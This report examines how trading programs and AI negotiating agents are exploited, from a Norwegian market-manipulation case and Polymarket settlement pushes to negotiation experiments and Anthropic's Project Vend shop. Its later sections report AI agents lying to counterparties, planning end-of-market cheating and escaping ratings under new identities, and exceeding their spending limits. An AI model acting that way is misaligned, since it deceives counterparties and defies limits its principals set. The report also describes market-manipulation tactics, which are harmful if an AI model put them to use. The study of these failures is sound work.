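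The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times, and its staff discussed the pattern repeatedly from December 2007. They assigned an investigator in February 2008. On 14 March, the head of surveillance halted trading in one of the shares, Odfjell B, because it had become so volatile. The charges against one trader nevertheless cover the period up to 31 March, more than two weeks after the halt. The judgment mentions no alarm at Timber Hill.

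Timber Hill could have found the pattern in its own records. Markouts would have been hard to calculate because few others quoted prices in these shares. But each sequence ended with the trader holding no shares, so the cash paid and received gave the exact profit or loss. A customer who buys at the ask and sells at the bid minutes later normally loses the spread. If ordinary customers profited from 10 percent of such round trips and an exploiter from 80 percent, the sequential test described earlier, with an alarm line of 1,000, would catch the exploiter after about six round trips on average. Market records showed which broker had handled a trade but not which client, so Timber Hill might have had to match purchases with sales broker by broker.

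### Why the court acquitted the traders

A district court gave the traders suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days in 2010. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2012 by three votes to two.

The majority and minority judges agreed that the conduct fitted the legal definition of market manipulation, because the small purchases gave a misleading signal of demand and produced artificial prices. The majority, while expressing doubt, still voted to acquit because it held that the law was not meant to punish everything its wording covers.

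Several facts weighed in the traders' favour. Expert witnesses said the market generally accepted such trading. The trades were real, and the traders gave no false information. They were small operators who could do little harm to the wider market. They mostly bought fewer shares than Timber Hill was offering. The experts thought this had kept other investors from concluding that the price was too low. The majority also credited the traders with removing an inefficiency, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way.

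The majority added that it can be sound business to run a program with a weakness and treat counterparties' gains from it as a cost, since the alternative may cost more. This is reasonable when the operator knows its losses and can cap them. The judgment doesn't report what the program earned from other customers, so we can't tell from it whether Timber Hill was better off tolerating the losses. Larsen and Veiby had found the flaw independently, and a third trader with more money could have found it too.

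Judge Tønder, writing for the two dissenters, saw no legitimate purpose in creating an artificial price just to profit from it. Tønder thought traders who discover such a flaw should report it to the regulator rather than use it for months. Tønder also rejected the comparison with beating a bad trader, because a person who kept losing in this way would soon stop. The program could not correct itself, so it could be exploited until someone responsible for it noticed. Timber Hill may not have been the only party affected. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had moved the prices of the bank's own products.

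The dissent describes the danger of a static bot well. The majority's ruling means that an operator can't assume the law will protect such a bot, at least where the exploiters are small and trade openly.

### A bet on the price of XRP

An operator can protect a program like Timber Hill's by tying its quotes to an outside price. In January 2026, a trader on Polymarket got around that defence by moving the outside price.

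Each "Up" share in a Polymarket contract paid $1 if the cryptocurrency XRP rose during a 15-minute period on Saturday 17 January. CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity* reports that a trader bought Up shares so aggressively that their price reached 70 cents, although XRP had fallen 0.3 percent. Market-making bots kept selling, and the trader collected 77,000 shares at an average of 48 cents. Two minutes before the contract settled, a wallet reportedly linked to the trader bought $1 million of XRP, which raised its price by about 0.5 percent. The Up shares paid out, and the trader then sold the XRP.

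These shares brought in about $40,000 more than they cost, and the operation cost roughly $6,200. The reported total profit of $233,000 must therefore include gains from other contracts, and CoinMarketCap says the trader repeated the tactic in several thinly traded weekend markets. Much of the detail comes from another Polymarket user's posts, so the figures are less reliable than those in a court judgment.

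The bots' sales looked sensible at the time because XRP was down and an Up share at 70 cents appeared overpriced. An operator who calculated markouts from XRP's market price would have seen gains for the first 13 minutes. The orders were the warning sign, because someone kept paying more for a bet that appeared to be losing. Under Glosten and Milgrom's rule, the bots should have raised their estimate of the chance of "Up" after each purchase. The buyer had private information about their own plans rather than about XRP.

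A limit on position size would also have helped. At 48 cents a share, a buyer who was sure to win needed about 12,000 shares to recover the $6,200. If the bots had sold fewer than that in total, the push would have lost money. No single bot could enforce such a limit, but each operator could have estimated the cost of moving XRP on a quiet weekend and stopped selling when total holdings made a push profitable.

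The losing bots belonged to developers working alone, according to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Some shut down after the losses, while others kept trading and lost more money.

### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

The same kind of push occurred in much busier contracts, where market makers lost far less. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket contracts that pay $1 if Bitcoin's price ends a five-minute period at or above where it started. Polymarket originally settled each contract on a single price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. The main sample covers 16,073 contracts between 12 February and 8 April 2026.

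After the contract launched, traders began placing large orders on Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds of each period. Net buying or selling in those seconds rose by about 50 percent, relative to the rest of the period and to the months before any such contracts existed. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the bet was still close to even, which is when a small price movement is most likely to decide it.

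Dai and colleagues flagged the tenth of contracts with the largest final burst of trading, relative to typical trading earlier in the same five minutes. They did not use the contracts' prices or results in the selection. In flagged contracts where the market gave one side at least a 90 percent chance ten seconds before the end and the burst went against that side, the favourite lost 34.2 percent of the time. In unflagged contracts, such favourites lost 1 percent of the time.

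News in the last ten seconds could also cause one-sided trading and make the favoured outcome lose. Prices partly reversed within the next ten seconds, by about a quarter in near-even contracts, as expected after a push that carries no information. But most of the movement remained, so the reversal alone doesn't rule out news.

A rule change provides better evidence. From 14 August 2026, Polymarket settled the contract on the average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. Before the change, the final burst was about 3.3 times as large in near-even contracts as in others. Afterwards there was no detectable difference. News would not explain why the burst was larger in near-even contracts only under the old rule. Market makers who hedge could produce a similar pattern, but Dai and colleagues argue that hedgers would buy Bitcoin gradually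 as their exposure grew, rather than all at once at the end.

The evidence for manipulation across thousands of contracts is therefore strong, but the flag does not reliably show whether any one contract was manipulated. With the same threshold, the flag marked 10.3 percent of contracts in the 79 days before the change and 6.2 percent in an equal period afterwards. If pushing had stopped entirely and trading was otherwise similar, about six in ten of the earlier flags would have been ordinary bursts.

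### Who paid for the pushes

The blockchain records both sides of every Polymarket trade, which let the researchers calculate each account's profit before fees.

| Group | Accounts | Total in flagged contracts | Total in other contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected manipulators | 821 | +$8.22 million | +$0.09 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.62 million | +$3.11 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.61 million | −$3.20 million |

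This split is partly a result of how the researchers defined the groups. They counted an account as a suspected manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged contracts and made at least $2,000 on them, so some of the 821 may have just been lucky. Taking winners out of the other groups also makes those groups' losses look larger. This doesn't undermine the finding that market makers' losses were small, because the method can only overstate them.

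The same problem affects the comparison of suspected manipulators' profits before and after the rule change. The researchers identified 921 suspected manipulators in the 79 days before the change. These accounts had made $7.4 million on flagged contracts, but made only $8,000 on such contracts in the later period. If luck explained some of the earlier profits, accounts chosen for those profits would do worse later even if nothing had changed. But a 99.9 percent fall is hard to attribute to luck alone, particularly since 323 of the accounts were still trading.

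The market makers protected themselves by reducing the amount they offered near the current price. In the last ten seconds of near-even contracts, that amount was about 64 percent lower than the pattern in other contracts would predict. They lost an average of $381 on each flagged contract and gained $215 on each of the others. At those rates they would break even if 36 percent of contracts were flagged, but only 10 percent were. Their losses on flagged contracts were the kind of tolerable loss the Norwegian majority had in mind. By contrast, the solo developers' bots on the XRP contract kept selling and were left holding the losing side.

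Dai and colleagues' model predicts that market makers even gain from manipulation. In the model, Bitcoin traders who see someone buy the contract suspect that a late purchase of Bitcoin is only meant to push up the price, so they raise the price less than usual in response. That lowers an ordinary contract buyer's chance of winning, and the contract's market maker keeps part of the difference. The data don't show such a gain in the flagged contracts, but they do show that ordinary users bear most of the cost, as the model predicts.

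Pushing was also less common in longer contracts. Trading in the final seconds before Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contracts settled rose by only about 7 percent, with no reversal afterwards. But the XRP contract also lasted 15 minutes, so a longer contract doesn't give enough protection when the underlying market is thin. Even for Bitcoin, 44 percent of the flagged five-minute contracts fell on weekends, compared with 27 percent of the others.

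### The losses nobody reports

These cases became public because someone outside the losing firm could see the trades. The Oslo exchange had a surveillance department, another Polymarket user described the XRP trades online, and the researchers had the blockchain's records. A company whose agent negotiates by private message has no such outside observers, and it may have good reason not to disclose a loss.

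We therefore can't tell from public cases how often counterparties exploit trading programs or how much the average victim loses. Public cases are also a poor guide to how long exploitation lasts. If an operator stops it on the first day, there is rarely anything to prosecute or report, and if nobody notices it, there is no case. The four months at Timber Hill could be unusually long or short.

Even with a complete record of trades, an investigator can miss gains that are small or split across accounts. The researchers in the Bitcoin study could not tell when several accounts had the same owner, so under their rule, a person who made $1,900 through each of ten accounts would have earned $19,000 without counting as a suspected manipulator.

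### What it costs never to check the outside price

Researchers can measure one type of loss without waiting for a victim to report it. Many blockchains host automated market makers, which are pools of two assets that anyone can trade with at prices set by a fixed formula. The people who deposit the assets, called liquidity providers, share the trading fees and the losses. A simple pool doesn't look up prices elsewhere, so its price changes only when someone trades with it.

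Uniswap v2, a widely used design, keeps the product of the pool's two holdings constant, apart from fees. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, which makes its price $100 a token. The market price then rises to $105. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences between markets, buys tokens from the pool until the pool's price is also $105. The arbitrageur pays $2,469.51 for 24.1 tokens that are worth $2,530.49 elsewhere, gaining $60.98 at the pool's expense.

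Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, compare the pool with an imaginary portfolio that always holds the same assets but trades at the outside market price. The difference between the two, before fees, is loss-versus-rebalancing. For an equal-weight pool like this one, the expected loss is

daily loss = pool value × (daily volatility)² / 8

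With volatility of 5 percent a day, the pool loses 0.05² / 8, or about 0.03 percent, of its value daily. On $200,000, that is $62.50 a day, which adds up to about 11 percent over a year. Doubling the volatility quadruples the loss. With a fee of 0.3 percent, the pool needs about $20,800 of ordinary trading a day to cover the $62.50.

The loss also depends on how the pool's value is split between the two assets. *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026) gives the general formula, in which θ(1 − θ)/2 replaces the 1/8 and θ is one asset's share of the value. A pool with an 80–20 split loses about 0.02 percent a day at the same volatility, because it trades less when the price moves.

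A pool always sells tokens too cheaply after the outside price rises and pays too much for them after it falls. But the method the Norwegian traders used against Timber Hill's program would earn nothing from a pool, because before fees, anyone who buys tokens from it and sells them straight back receives exactly what they paid, however they divide the orders.

An operator can easily miss this loss. If the price in the example returns to $100, arbitrageurs sell the 24.1 tokens back, and the pool again holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000. Many investors measure "impermanent loss", which compares the pool with its original holdings and would be zero here. But the imaginary portfolio, which sold those tokens at $105 and bought them back at $100, is worth $120.50 more than the pool.

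Changes in the value of the holdings also obscure the loss to arbitrageurs. In a real Uniswap v2 pool trading ether against a digital dollar, Milionis and colleagues found that market movements accounted for 99.991 percent of the variation in profit. Subtracting the imaginary portfolio's profit removes most of this noise. They calculate that without this correction, a researcher would need more than 11,000 times as much data to study fees and arbitrage losses equally precisely. Updating the imaginary portfolio once an hour worked about as well as once a minute. An operator whose agent holds an inventory can make the same correction before looking for exploitation.

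Fees may not cover the loss. *The Price of Liquidity* (2025), which examines a real Uniswap pool and a simulated one, reports losses about 1.95 percent greater than fees over 30-day periods, or a net loss of about $2 for every $100 in fees. Other pools can do better or worse, depending on how many ordinary customers they attract.

The formula also assumes that arbitrageurs can trade any amount at the outside price. *Arbitrage with bounded liquidity* (2025) points out that they cannot, even on Binance. For a rarely traded token, an arbitrageur's own orders move the outside price, so the pool loses less than the formula predicts.

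### How much fees help

Fees also discourage arbitrage directly, since an arbitrageur trades only when the price gap is larger than the fee. Nezlobin and Tassy (2025), in *Loss-Versus-Rebalancing under Deterministic and Generalized block-times*, estimate the effect for blockchains that process trades in batches, or blocks, at regular intervals. Their formula implies that a spread of γ divides the loss by

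1 + 0.858 × γ / σ

where σ is the typical price movement between two blocks. If blocks are 12 seconds apart and volatility is 5 percent a day, σ is about 0.059 percent. A fee of 0.3 percent on each purchase and sale makes a spread of 0.6 percent.

| Fee per trade | Daily loss to arbitrageurs on a $200,000 pool |
|---|---|
| None | $62.50 |
| 0.05% | $25.40 |
| 0.3% | $6.40 |
| 1% | $2.10 |

A fixed fee that works in calm markets protects the pool poorly in volatile ones. If volatility doubles to 10 percent a day, the loss with a 0.3 percent fee rises from $6.40 to about $47. Keeping the loss at $6.40 would require a fee of about 2.6 percent. If volatility instead fell to 2.5 percent a day, a 0.025 percent fee would be enough. An adjustable fee can rise and fall with volatility, so that ordinary customers pay little on calm days. But few of them would pay 2.6 percent to trade on volatile days,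 and without them the pool earns little even if arbitrageurs take almost nothing.

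## Controlled experiments with AI negotiators

In an experiment, researchers decide what each side knows and can repeat the same deal with a different agent. They can therefore measure losses that a company might conceal or never notice.

### One market, run four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company set up among 69 of its employees in December 2025, with AI agents acting for both buyers and sellers. The company's Claude model interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. An agent then spent up to $100 on that person's behalf and sold their belongings, without checking with them before closing a deal.

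Anthropic ran the market four times with the same employees and belongings. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, released in November 2025. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller model from October 2025. The employees did not know that the models differed. They exchanged the goods after only one run, an all-Opus run in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

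Prices for the same item depended on the model. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was more than a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The estimates may overstate the difference in bargaining skill, since Opus agents could also have been better at finding good trading partners.

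The employees did not notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus as their agent in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split this uneven often occurs by chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus.

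The bike's owner could not have discovered the loss from the $38 sale alone. The buyer paid the agreed price, and nothing in the conversation showed that another agent would have got $65. The parallel markets made the loss visible by providing a second sale of the same bike for comparison, which a normal market doesn't have.

Even a person who saw both results would have learned little from their own sales. Among 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic's reported significance level implies that this difference varied by about $9 from item to item. Agents in the real market averaged fewer than three sales each. With three sales, chance would typically shift the average difference by about $5, more than the $3.64 advantage.

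Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not help either. Aggressive buyers paid no less, and although aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices their owners had set. In this market, the choice of model and the opening price mattered more than the tone of the instructions.

### Weak agents and leaked budgets

Opus had no private information that Haiku lacked, so the employees with Haiku lost to a better bargainer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied unequal models in negotiations where the seller knew more. AI agents bargained over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Both sides knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The nine models ranged from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from early 2025.

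The benchmark was a set of deals in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself. When GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen2.5 models from 2024 replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the seller, the average price fell by 7 to 14 percent. When they replaced it as the buyer, the price rose by only 1 to 2 percent. The sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage than the price did. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14 percent lower price removes 70 percent of the profit.

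Some buyers paid more than the list price, mostly when their budget was 20 percent above it. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked early how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers answered, despite instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary. The seller then asked for something close to that amount, and the buyer accepted. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek models did not overpay in this way.

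A generous budget also made agents settle sooner. Buyers with less to spend got better prices, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the best and worst results. An operator can test for this by having an agent buy the same product with several budgets. If it pays more when it has more to spend, it is either revealing its budget or settling too early.

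The operator can also withhold the full budget from the agent and use ordinary code to block any purchase above it. Instructions alone do not reliably keep an agent within its budget. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8 percent of cases, and o3, the strongest negotiator in the study, did so in 2.7 percent.

### Accurate beliefs without better deals

A seller who learns the buyer's budget has an obvious price to ask for. Knowing which terms the buyer cares about is harder to use, because the seller has to give up one thing to get another. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether AI agents could use that knowledge to make such trades.

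The AI agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty. Each side had its own priorities. The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations for each version. They used Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. In the Qwen results below, a score of 0 means the deal is no better for the agent than walking away, and 1 means it is the agent's ideal deal.

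| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance, but the seller did not profit from knowing more.

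The agents had understood the information. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70 percent of informed buyers' inferences about the seller's main priorities were correct.

Sellers used their knowledge mainly to please the buyer. A seller who knows that the buyer wants a luxury interior could offer it in exchange for a higher price. But when sellers gave up their preferred interior or car model, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when buyers gave up theirs. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

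Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name a concession and a demand before every offer. This brought the deals no closer to the best available ones. Among informed pairs, failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 percent, which could be due to chance but doesn't suggest an improvement.

In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, uninformed agents took more of the gain than informed ones. The informed agents were also systematically dishonest and their counterparties mildly credulous, yet the lies did not produce better deals. *PieArena* (2026) reports that three models from late 2025 also lie frequently, at rates of about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An operator who finds a lie in a transcript should therefore still check the price before concluding that the agent lost money by it.

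### Spotting a saboteur

The car buyers and sellers met only once, so they had no past behaviour to judge each other by. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) had the same five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues to settle, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but the other four could pass a deal without it. Every project had at least one deal that all four should have preferred to no agreement.

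After each game, the agents gave one another trust scores, which they carried into the next game. The researchers compared three scoring methods: agents chose their own criteria, followed a fixed list of behaviours, or counted good and bad actions, which a formula turned into a score. By the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur a lower score than every honest party in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments.

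The main tests used Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. The table gives the share of games that ended in agreement when one of the honest parties was a hard bargainer and agents chose their own criteria for trust.

| What the agents received | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Their own trust scores | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Their own scores and instructions for using them | 68.5% | 52.5% |
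| The same instructions, with a score of 0.5 for everyone | 49.0% | 31.0% |

Identifying the saboteur did not help Grok agents until the researchers told them how to use the scores in their proposals and votes. Agreement stayed near its original level when the agents had these instructions but every score was the same, so the instructions alone were not enough.

The researchers also tested whether instructions helped agents form better scores or make better use of them. They gave Grok agents with instructions the scores that Grok agents without instructions had formed. Across the three scoring methods, agreement rose by an average of 25 percentage points, almost all of the 25.8-point gain from instructions.

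Gemini agents identified the saboteur more reliably with this scoring method but benefited less from knowing who it was. When two of the honest parties were hard bargainers, 47 percent of Gemini's games ended in agreement, whether the agents had no scores, scores alone, or scores and instructions.

In about 90 percent of Gemini's failed games in that harder setting, a hard bargainer had rejected a deal that every honest party should have accepted. Suppose an agent gets 67 points if there is no agreement and someone offers it a deal worth 77. Holding out for a deal worth 92 makes sense only if the chance of getting it is above 40 percent. If the saboteur always votes no, every honest agent's vote is decisive, so a rejection is more likely to leave the agent with 67. The agents holding out usually knew who the saboteur was, but they rarely recognised in their private reasoning (0.8 percent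 of cases) that their own vote would decide the result.

The results may not extend to newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, reached agreement in 94.5 percent of games without any trust scores and almost never accepted less than its minimum. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Grok and Gemini partly because those models had more room to improve. The saboteur also had a simple aim and did not change tactics to protect its reputation. A counterparty that wants good deals for itself has more reason to behave well most of the time.

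### Bargaining with private information

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared AI agents with a theoretical ideal. A buyer and a seller negotiated how many units the buyer would order and what it would pay in total. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether customers would want about 80 units or about 40, and the seller considered each equally likely.

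The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. When the seller opens, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts. The seller therefore learns the buyer's type from the response, and either type reaches a deal within two rounds.

AI sellers instead opened with offers that averaged 60.5 units, close to the midpoint between 40 and 80, which suits neither buyer. With low demand, an order of 40 units would create an expected joint profit of about $961, while 60.5 units would create only about $581. With high demand, 80 units would create about $2,161, while 60.5 units would create about $1,809.

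Further bargaining corrected most of this. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, the agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible joint profit. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. If each extra round reduced the value of a deal by 10 percent, the delay would reduce it by about 20 percent in total. But two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so delay causes a large loss only when something else slows each round, such as a person who has to approve it.

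The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, all with instructions to reject contracts that would lose them money. At least one side accepted such a contract in 36.2 percent of negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini and 20 percent of those between copies of Qwen2.5-14B, both 2024 models that do not reason at length before answering. The rate was 2.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and zero for the three strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, all from late 2025. An operator of a weaker model can catch these contracts by having ordinary code calculate the expected profit before the agent signs.

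The strongest models still divided the profit unevenly when they negotiated with one another. When each model sold to the other two, Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent of the profit, GPT-5.2 kept 43 percent and Qwen3-Max kept 27 percent. An operator whose Qwen seller kept losing to Gemini buyers could easily suspect that the buyers had inside information. Testing the agent against equally informed models from several makers would show whether it does as badly against them.

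An agent that gets an even split may also have bargained badly. The researchers told both agents how costly delay was for each side, but the side with less to lose from delay still settled for too little. When delay cost the buyer much more, the buyer should have received about 13 percent of the profit but got 40 percent. When it cost the seller much more, the buyer should have received 91 percent but got 71 percent.

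### Sellers who lie about quality

Buyers in Liang and Xu's experiment knew exactly what they were ordering. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), AI buyers could not see quality before paying, like Akerlof's car buyer. All the agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The platform set the prices, so sellers could cheat only by advertising a low-quality product as a high-quality one.

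A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality sale, $1 on an honest low-quality sale and $6 by passing off low quality as high. A deceived buyer lost $4. In the basic version of the market, buyers could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after delivery, and everyone could see the totals later. In another version, sellers could also back a claim with an $8 deposit, called a warrant. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if it was false, leaving the seller with a $2 loss. Once buyers challenged more than a quarter of these claims, a seller earned less on average by lying than by making an honest high-quality sale.

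| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales with false claims | 46 | 14 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With ratings alone, about 13 percent of sales involved a false claim. Deposits reduced that to 3 percent, and both sides did better. The researchers ran each version only five times, and the number of false claims varied widely between runs.

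The sellers' plans help explain why ratings worked poorly. When the researchers questioned sellers before they acted, all of them planned to exploit the end of the market, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. The same incentive leads Aumann's informed player to use its information on the last day. About 63 percent of the sellers planned to return under a new identity, which would let them escape their ratings. The questions may have suggested some of these plans.

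Deposits also worked less well under price pressure. In another experiment, Lei and colleagues let sellers message each other and introduced warnings of a price war. Sellers made an average of 8.0 false claims with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference too small to mean much over five runs. All the ratings-only markets with messages had far fewer false claims than the original ratings-only market, so the size of the benefit from deposits depends heavily on the set-up.

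Reputation may not help a buyer who deals with a seller only once. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* reports on 600 simulated one-off markets for expert services, run under three sets of rules. Under one set, buyers could expect to lose money whatever goal the researchers gave the AI experts, including fairness.

### Recognising an exploiter and acting on it

An agent can lose because it does not recognise what the other side is doing, or because it recognises it but does not change its behaviour. Only two of these studies measured both recognition and response. Cosentino and colleagues found that accurate beliefs did not improve an agent's deals, and Sarker and colleagues found that accurate suspicion led to more agreements only for some models and instructions. Together, these results are evidence of a gap between recognising and acting in several 2025 models.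 Neither study tested this report's central case, in which an agent discovers that a counterparty is exploiting its mispriced offers.

The other results have different explanations. In Liang and Xu's study, 79 percent of the loss-making errors came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. These buyers believed the bad contracts were profitable, so they saw nothing to act on. The buyers in Lei and colleagues' market learned of the deception after delivery, but with ratings alone they had no way to recover their money. The deposit gave them a useful response by changing the market rather than the agent. In Project Deal, nobody recognised the loss.

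An operator can find which step is failing by having the agent record an estimate before each decision, such as the chance that the counterparty is informed. If the estimates are poor, the agent needs better evidence or a statistical test of the counterparty's record. If they are accurate but a higher estimate does not change the agent's offers, more evidence will not help, and the operator should calculate the response outside the language model. One way is to raise the price in proportion to the estimated probability, as in the earlier example of a returning counterparty.

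*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) offers some support for calculating the response. It compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian programs in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian programs gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive offers. People and language models gained about the same amount.

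### Newer models and trained opponents

Models from 2026 still have trouble with dishonest suppliers and repeat bargaining. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. The agents bought stock from suppliers, about a quarter of which turned fraudulent. Fixed rules set the suppliers' prices and concessions, and a language model only put them into words, so an agent could not talk a supplier into breaking its rules.

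GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the most money, about ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first in both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet finished in the middle on profit. An agent's total profit is therefore a poor guide to whether suppliers are cheating it. Extra checks might have cost GPT-5.6 Sol more than the fraud did, so the ranking alone does not show that it should have been more careful.

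The models also learned little from dealing repeatedly with the same honest suppliers. Across 8,647 repeat purchases, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices as the year went on. This may be partly because the system deleted old messages when the agent's working memory filled up, and the agent could keep only 20 notes of its own. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview improved the most, though the team that built the benchmark also develops the Qwen models. Fan and colleagues published these results in August 2026, so they do not cover models released that autumn.

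Most of these experiments pitted general-purpose models against each other. Such models often fail to use an advantage, but training can change that. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports that a model trained as a seller captured more of the available margin than the 2026 models GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It learned to reject some offers and make calculated counter-offers, while the general-purpose models made larger concessions. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model, to earn more from bargaining, which made it a stronger but less honest negotiator. An operator who tests an agent only against general-purpose models could therefore badly underestimate how much a trained counterparty would take from it.

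## Trials of AI agents in charge of real money

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, have let AI agents run real shops. Customers could haggle for as long as they liked, and many tried to talk the agents into bad deals.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with employees over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

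### Discounts that kept coming back

Customers talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and others then used those discounts to negotiate lower prices for themselves. Claudius also gave items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the metal cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

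These customers could look up the price of tungsten, which Claudius had not done, and they had learned that Claudius gave in to requests. But Claudius also lost money when no one was exploiting it, so an operator who saw only the shop's falling balance could not have told exploitation from bad management. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one for free.

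Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off. When one of them pointed out that about 99 percent of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius called this "an excellent point." If nearly every customer gets that discount, the shop must list an item that costs it $3 at $4 to break even. After more discussion, Claudius announced a plan to simplify its prices and end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

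Anthropic concluded that Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. It suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests. Memory was also a problem, because the shop's full history did not fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, and Claudius depended on notes it wrote for itself. The discounts may have returned because Claudius lost track of its plan, or because it remembered the plan and gave in anyway. An operator could test this by writing the new rule into the agent's permanent instructions. If the discounts still came back, forgetting would not be the cause, and the checkout software should reject the codes itself.

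Claudius could have detected the loss on the cubes at the first below-cost sale simply by comparing the price with the cost. Identifying the customers responsible takes longer. Suppose ordinary customers get a below-cost price on 5 percent of their purchases and a persistent haggler gets one on 50 percent. The sequential test described earlier, with an alarm line of 1,000, would identify the haggler after about eight purchases on average. Claudius had no customer database, so it could not have run this test.

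### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), reports that the shop did much better and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The shop switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and opened branches in New York and London.

| Change | What it did |
|---|---|
| Customer records | Let Claudius track customers, orders and deliveries |
| Cost information | Showed what the shop had paid for each item in stock |
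| Payment links | Let Claudius collect money before ordering an item |
| Fixed procedure for new requests | Made Claudius research the price and delivery time before quoting, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits |
| Supervising agent | Cut discounts by about 80 percent and halved giveaways, but tripled refunds and doubled store credits |

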